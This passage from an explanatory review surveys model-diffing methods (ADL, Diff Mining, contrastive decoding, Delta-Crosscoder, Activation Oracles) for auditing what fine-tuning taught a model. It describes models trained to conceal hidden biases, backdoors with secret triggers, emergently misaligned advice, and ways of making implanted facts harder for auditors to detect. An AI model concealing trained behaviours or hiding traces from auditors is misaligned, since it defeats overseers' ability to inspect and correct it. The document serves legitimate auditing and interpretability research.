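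This account makes two predictions. Removing the shift should make the model worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents and better at predicting ordinary text. To test them, the team ran both models on the same text and edited the fine-tuned model's activation at every token:

*h*(edited) = *P* *h*(base) + (*I* − *P*) *h*(fine-tuned), where *P* = *δδ*ᵀ / ‖*δ*‖²

Minder had used the same kind of swap to find the context knob, but here the value along *δ* comes from the base model. For example, if *δ* is (2, 0), the base activation is (1, 2) and the fine-tuned activation is (3, 1), then the edited activation is (1, 1).

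The team measured the edit's effect as the change in cross-entropy loss, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. The edit raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models the team tested, as the account predicts. It lowered the loss on ordinary text in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, which also fits the account.

Gemma 3 1B was a partial exception. Its loss on ordinary text rose slightly, about as much as when the team made the same edit along unrelated control directions. They had built these by subtracting pairs of the base model's activations at random tokens, and in the other models such edits had almost no effect. The authors attribute the difference to fine-tuning, which they think moved Gemma's activations so far that restoring old values along any direction did damage. If so, the experiment cannot show whether the shift itself harms Gemma on ordinary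 text. The first prediction still held for Gemma, because the loss on the cake-style documents rose much more than with the control directions.

### Mixing in unrelated text

If monotonous data cause the trace, adding varied data should weaken it. To test this, the team added different amounts of ordinary web text to the same 40,000 false-fact documents and fine-tuned three small models on the mixtures. They also measured how well each model had learned the false facts, using multiple-choice questions, open questions and a choice between a true and a false account.

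At a ratio of 1:0.1, or one web text for every ten documents, the trace was already much weaker. In Llama 3.2 1B it fell to the baseline, but that model also learned the false facts less well. In the other two models, learning of the false facts declined considerably less. At 1:1, no agent averaged a grade above 2. At 1:2, steering had little more effect than it did without fine-tuning, though Patchscope still found some relevant tokens in Qwen3 1.7B.

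The abstract of the conference paper, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in the Activation Differences*, describes mixing as enough to remove the bias, but the paper's measurements support only the weaker claim that mixing reduces it. When the team repeated the projection experiment on the 1:2 models, removing the shift still did about half as much damage to predictions of the fine-tuning documents as before. With the misaligned models, an agent using ADL still beat the best agent without it, even after the team had mixed in ordinary conversations.

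Training on fewer false-fact documents also reduced the trace, but the models then learned the facts less well. Blocking the direction during fine-tuning, a technique called concept ablation, helped only modestly.

### A reader's objections

In the comments on the post, one reader accepted the evidence for overfitting but wondered whether the shift was the same in every context or depended on the text. Minder replied that averaging over 10,000 unrelated texts makes the observed bias mostly independent of context. This is true of the part that ADL measures, but an average cannot show how much context-dependent change it has cancelled out.

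Minder also compared the average differences at the first 256 positions in the cake version of Qwen3 1.7B. Only the difference at the first token pointed in a notably different direction, and the later ones soon converged. The first token is unusual because its activation is extremely large and models often use it as an "attention sink", a token that receives attention when attending to other tokens would be less useful. This peculiarity led the team to the phenomenon. They were looking for the main directions of change on unrelated text and found that the difference at the first token dominated.

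The reader next suspected LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Most of the organisms used it, and its restricted updates might have produced an unusually simple shift. Minder answered that models with full fine-tuning showed the same thing, and in the paper's comparison of the two methods, the trace was slightly stronger with full fine-tuning. The reader had also asked whether the readable words came from changes to the final step that produces logits, but LoRA had not altered that step in most of the organisms.

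The reader expected the trace to grow smoothly if a model's weights moved gradually from their original values to their fine-tuned ones, and to match the results of mixing unrelated text into the training data. Minder saw these as different processes. Moving the weights part of the way should resemble training for less time, and even the first batch of cake documents would push the model towards a constant bias. With mixed data, that batch already contains unrelated text, so a constant bias is no longer the best solution. Minder also suggested that a closer analysis of the main directions of change might recover the trace even from models trained on mixed data.

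### Making a false fact less conspicuous

The false-fact organisms also raise the question of whether a model really accepts what the documents teach it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B and tested whether the model used each fact in related tasks, defended it when challenged and represented it internally like a true one. Facts taught through synthetic documents often passed all three tests, but when challenged, the model tended to abandon facts introduced by a prompt. Claims that contradict basic knowledge remained fragile. A model trained to believe gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text about it. Minder and Dumas ran the experiments on how prominent the implanted facts were in the model's activations.

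Slocum and colleagues also found that putting the same short tag at the start of every synthetic document, and leaving the tag out of the training loss, works better than mixing alone. The model could then learn to bring up the subject after the tag instead of everywhere. Combining the tag with an equal amount of web text almost eliminated the model's ability to name the implanted fact when told that it had recently been fine-tuned on something false. This had little effect on how deeply the model held the belief. The model still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than before.

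### What the traces mean for research on model organisms

Safety researchers often use narrow fine-tunes to test whether a technique could detect a hidden property in a real model. Minder and colleagues warned, based on their results, that success in these tests may be weak evidence that the technique would work on a real model if the training subject is visible in the fine-tuned model's activations on any random web page. They also warned that these fine-tunes may be poor stand-ins for chat-tuning and other broad training, where the data are varied and serve many purposes.

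The team checked this by applying ADL to ordinary chat-tuning in three pairs of Qwen and Llama models. They found no clear trace except at one position in Qwen3 1.7B, where the judge marked seven Chinese phrases as relevant, including "on this basis" and "under the condition". The companies' training data were not available, so the researchers could not tell whether these phrases meant anything and had to substitute a public chat dataset in their measurements.

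The results are good evidence that chat-tuning does not leave the same kind of obvious trace in these models, but they do not show that it changes little. ADL uses the opening of plain web text, which does not normally contain the template tokens that surround a chat message. In the crosscoder work, much of the chat model's behaviour depended on those tokens.

Results fell in between for three models with more realistic training, which other researchers had fine-tuned to interpret food, biomedical or aerial images. The models showed almost no trace, yet an agent that used ADL and asked no questions still clearly outperformed one that asked 50 questions without ADL. Letting the ADL agent ask five questions removed most of this advantage. The agent could not send images, so it often described a picture in words and asked the model to describe it back. This distracted the agent from the correct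 answer it had already seen.

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training of a model organism, as long as the organism keeps its intended property. They remain optimistic about using harder and more realistic organisms to evaluate diffing methods, with interpretability agents as the judges. Their tests on emergent misalignment give some grounds for this optimism. Adding ordinary conversations to the harmful advice made the training subject harder to read, but the models still misbehaved. How often they misbehaved depended much more on the choice of subject than on the mixing.

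## Diff Mining and the competing methods

If fine-tuning shifts every activation towards baking, as ADL suggests, it should also change the model's predictions. "Cake" should become a slightly more likely next word even in a football report. Diff Mining looks for such changes by comparing the logits that the two models give each possible next token, without using their activations.

Greg Kocher, an independent researcher, is the first author of the August 2026 paper, followed by West, Dumas and Minder. Kocher conceived the method and ran most of the experiments. Kocher worked within Minder and Dumas's toolkit for comparing diffing methods. According to Kocher and colleagues, West and Minder developed the idea of borrowing from topic modelling, a way of sorting words into themes. Minder also helped generalise the method, gave guidance throughout and wrote substantial parts of the paper.

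### Counting the tokens that fine-tuning promotes

Both models read the same ordinary web text. At each position, Diff Mining calculates a difference for every token *v* in the vocabulary:

*d*(*v*) = logit of *v* in the fine-tuned model − logit of *v* in the base model

At each position in a text, Diff Mining shortlists the *K* tokens with the largest increases. It then counts how many shortlists each token appears on and returns the most frequent tokens. Reasonable settings are *K* = 100 and the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, which give 30,000 shortlists.

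An invented example with three contexts and four tokens shows why the method counts appearances instead of averaging the logit differences. The first three rows give these differences, and *K* is 2.

| Text so far | cake | oven | goal | law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The match ended" | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| "Parliament passed the" | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 6.0 |
| "She opened the" | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
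| Number of shortlists | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average difference | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

"Law" has the highest average because of one large jump, but only "cake" is on every shortlist. On real models, Kocher and colleagues found that averaging gave noisy results or no results. In a Qwen3 1.7B model trained on the false cake documents, the logit for "cake" rose in 29,862 of 30,000 contexts.

A single list is hard to interpret when a model has learned several things. For such cases the team used non-negative matrix factorization. They arranged the differences in a matrix *M* with one row per context and one column per token, kept only the *K* largest positive values in each row, and looked for two much smaller matrices such that

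*M* ≈ *WH*

Each row of *H* is a topic (a set of weighted tokens), and each row of *W* gives the amount of each topic in one context. No entry can be negative, so topics can add up but not cancel out. Tokens that rise in the same contexts therefore tend to end up in the same topic.

The team tried this with five topics on a model that had learned false facts about both cakes and code comments. One topic contained baking terms in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly coding terms. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings in the synthetic documents. The separation was imperfect, since "Cake" also appeared in the coding topic and the all-caps topic.

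The scored comparison with ADL used cake versions of Qwen3 1.7B whose training data contained up to two web texts for every false document. At every ratio, more of Diff Mining's tokens than ADL's were relevant, and an interpretability agent earned higher grades with them. However, the comparison covered only one model and one subject, and it used ADL's Logit Lens tokens rather than its Patchscope tokens, which are usually clearer. The unscored examples are more varied. The top tokens included "cats" and "kitten" for the cat-loving model, and "selfies" for a taboo model whose secret word was "smile".

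### Searching for 52 hidden biases

A more demanding test came from an auditing game, in which researchers try to discover what a model is hiding. The model's developers had taught it that reward models, which score answers during AI training, have 52 strange preferences, such as liking chocolate in every recipe. They then trained it to conceal this. Not all of the human teams that investigated the original model succeeded, even after tens of researcher-hours.

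On an open replication built on Llama 3.3 70B, one pass of Diff Mining over web text found tokens related to at least a third of the biases. "Kotlin", a programming language that features in one of the biases, ranked fifth, and "chocolate" ranked eighth. The tokens found also depended on the text used. Multilingual text brought up colour words, which match a bias about colours in Spanish answers, and maths problems brought up "odds", which matches a bias about how to write probabilities.

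This is less than identifying a third of the biases, because Kocher and colleagues could see the full list of biases when they matched tokens to them, and some matches are loose. For instance, "math" counts towards a bias for reassuring users that maths can be difficult. An auditor who saw only the tokens would know where to look but not what the model does there. They therefore recommend Diff Mining as an early step in an audit.

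They also acknowledge that their evaluation is limited and that the language models used as agents and graders add noise. The method needs two models with the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. It also needs probabilities for many tokens at each position, but some commercial services reveal only the top few. The lists can also contain distractions. When the training data included more web text, pornographic terms often rose in the lists, perhaps because further training undid earlier suppression of them.

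### Having the model write out what it learned

Contrastive Decoding Diffing (CDD) also compares probabilities, but uses them to generate whole passages. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, gave each fine-tuned model either nothing or a single word such as "The" or "In", and let it continue as plain text, without the markers of a chat. At each step they chose the next token using the score

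(1 + *β*) log *p*(fine-tuned) − *β* log *p*(base)

With the default *β* = 1, a token's new probability is proportional to *p*(fine-tuned)² / *p*(base). For example, if the fine-tuned model gives "Professional" a probability of 0.2 and "first" 0.4, while the base model gives them 0.02 and 0.4, their weights are 2 and 0.4. "Professional" goes from half as likely as "first" to five times as likely. To keep the text coherent, the method excludes any token less than a tenth as likely as the top token under the fine-tuned model.

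The team at Samsung's AI Center in Warsaw tested CDD on the same 20 false-fact models that Minder and colleagues had used. A language model summarised 50 passages from each, and another graded the summary. A grade of 4 required at least two exact names, numbers or mechanisms from the implanted facts, and a 5 required at least five. CDD averaged 4 or more on 16 of the 20 models, while ADL's overall average was 2.42. The paper reports that CDD won on 19 models, but its table shows a tie on one of those, the Roman concrete version of Qwen3 1.7B.

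The grading favors CDD because the average difference that ADL uses seems to contain the subject of the training documents but not their exact facts. CDD was also faster. On models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, it took 17 seconds on average, compared with 2,906 for ADL, which makes it about 170 times faster. On the 32-billion-parameter model, it was 41 times faster. ADL spends much of its time trying out steering strengths and having a judge model assess the results.

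More surprisingly, fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3 32B revealed much of what they had learned when they wrote outside the chat format without amplification. Their passages, generated with no comparison to the base model and no tokens excluded, scored 2.84 and 3.13, while ADL averaged about 2.4 and 2.1. The default amplification raised the scores to 4.31 and 3.49.

CDD also recovered details that nobody had meant to teach the models. A fictional expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez appeared in its passages for all five false-fact subjects. The language model that wrote the training documents had kept reusing the name. It occurred in 56% of the documents about the ALS drug and in 48% of CDD's passages from the models trained on them.

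### A crosscoder for small changes

*Delta-Crosscoder*, a March 2026 paper from researchers in Montreal, takes the opposite approach and looks further inside the model. An ordinary crosscoder tends to miss narrow fine-tuning because rare changes contribute little to its reconstruction error. The new version adds a second error term for the difference between the models:

‖(*h*(fine-tuned) − *h*(base)) − Σⱼ *f*ⱼ (*c*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ)‖²

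Here *b*ⱼ and *c*ⱼ are latent *j*'s directions in the base and fine-tuned models, and the sum covers only the 80% of latents reserved for what the models do not share. Shared latents therefore cannot represent the change. The training data also include answers generated by each model, which make the effects of fine-tuning more prominent.

The researchers tested the methods on ten model organisms. They counted a success when steering with a latent and reading the texts that activated it most both pointed to the fine-tuning. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, a crosscoder with permanently shared latents on six, and two plain BatchTopK versions on four each. To check for false alarms, the researchers also compared a model with an identical copy. Every latent scored between 0.492 and 0.506 on a scale where 0.5 means fully shared.

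The comparison with ADL is less direct. A language model graded a fixed set of examples and answers produced by steering, without questioning the models, and the researchers compared its grades with the best results Minder and colleagues had published. The two methods scored about the same on false facts and emergent misalignment, and both got full marks on the taboo word, but ADL did better on the cat-loving model. By default, the crosscoder's training data also include the fine-tuning data, so some of the examples the grader reads may come directly from the fine-tuning data and reveal the answer. The researchers report that leaving these data out made no qualitative difference.

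### Asking another model about the activations

Minder and Dumas also contributed to a method that gives answers in ordinary language instead of lists of tokens. An Activation Oracle is a language model trained to accept another model's activations as part of its prompt and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples, including questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words before or after the activations.

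Minder and Dumas ran the test on models trained to give bad financial, medical or sports advice. They gave the oracle the same activation differences that ADL uses and asked it to describe what was happening in the text. Although the oracle had never seen such differences in training, an agent given its answers averaged about 2 out of 5, the same as an agent given ADL's results. Both did slightly better than agents that used only the models' own answers. A grade of 2 meant that the agent had identified the subject of the bad advice. Higher grades required it to notice misbehaviour that most of these models barely showed, because half of their training data was ordinary chat.

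Oracles need no tuning for each new model, but they often guess wrongly and rarely signal doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), a follow-up by Bauer, De Schamphelaere, Nanda and colleagues, made the answers more specific, but the oracles still frequently invented details. Asking the same question repeatedly helps. On the taboo-word test, 47% of single answers were correct. Keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed raised this to 94%, but left an answer for only 19% of cases.

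### Do a model's internals add anything?

In ADL's original evaluation, an agent with ADL did far better than one that could only ask the models questions. Diff Mining and CDD extract much more from the models' outputs than such questioning does, and both beat ADL. The original result therefore shows that activations reveal more than a conversation with the models, but it does not show that activations contain information the outputs lack.

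An auditor who cannot see models' probabilities has only their text to compare. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, including Nanda, 2026) tested two ways of comparing text. The researchers collected answers from pairs of models to 1,000 real user prompts. In one method, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and the researchers grouped and summarised them. In the other, a third model read the answers, and an SAE on that model identified concepts that were more common in the answers of one model in the pair.

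The two methods were about equally accurate on new prompts. When a new version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began using more tables, the first method described tables, while the SAE method described the punctuation that forms them. These results are good evidence that auditors don't need an SAE to summarise differences in text. They are only weak evidence about the value of examining model internals, because neither method looked inside the models being compared.

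The case for relying on outputs is that a learned behaviour matters only if it eventually affects what the model produces, and the logits combine the effects of every layer. Auditing results also support this approach. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an agent different tools for investigating 56 models with hidden behaviours. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with a tool that had the model continue many varied pieces of text. No tool that used internals did as well. Tools that used internals did help on some models trained on synthetic documents, where the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%, but not on models trained on example conversations. The agent could not compare a model with its earlier version, so the study did not test diffing.

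One argument for methods that use a model's internals is that test prompts may not bring out every behaviour. One model in the study by Kempf and colleagues had learned to assume that its user was a woman. Neither text method discovered this, because few of the prompts were likely to reveal it. Kempf and colleagues thought that access to internals might have revealed it. Researchers at Google DeepMind then tried an agent that wrote its own prompts and compared the fine-tuned model's answers with the original model's. The agent also missed the assumption, but it found that the fine-tuned model gave shorter and plainer answers. The researchers blamed the model organism, because its side effects were more noticeable than its intended behaviour. Activation Oracles did better on models of this kind than earlier methods based on internals, but the researchers in those tests already knew what to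 ask.

Methods based on a model's internals may also be more useful when the model's explanations are unreliable. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark that controls whether models explain their decisions honestly, found that prompting matched or beat every such method when the explanations were faithful, but that some of these methods helped when the explanations were missing or false.

The most direct comparison uses backdoors, behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) applied Diff Mining, ADL and a comparison of the models' weights to the same backdoored models. Diff Mining did as well as any other method on the standard backdoors. When training had removed the backdoor's traces from ordinary text, Diff Mining and ADL both failed, but comparing the weights still usually worked. If examining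 a model's internals has an advantage here, it comes from the weights, because average activations depend on the same visible trace as outputs do.

Methods that use outputs now have a better record than methods that use internals at identifying the subject of a narrow fine-tune, provided that an auditor can get both models' probabilities. Internals are harder to replace when the aim is to find what produces a behaviour and change it. In the misaligned models, *Delta-Crosscoder* found one latent that controlled harmful advice and another that controlled refusals. Steering against the first made the fine-tuned models' answers less harmful, and adding it to the original models made them misbehave, which suggests that fine-tuning had activated something already present in the original models.
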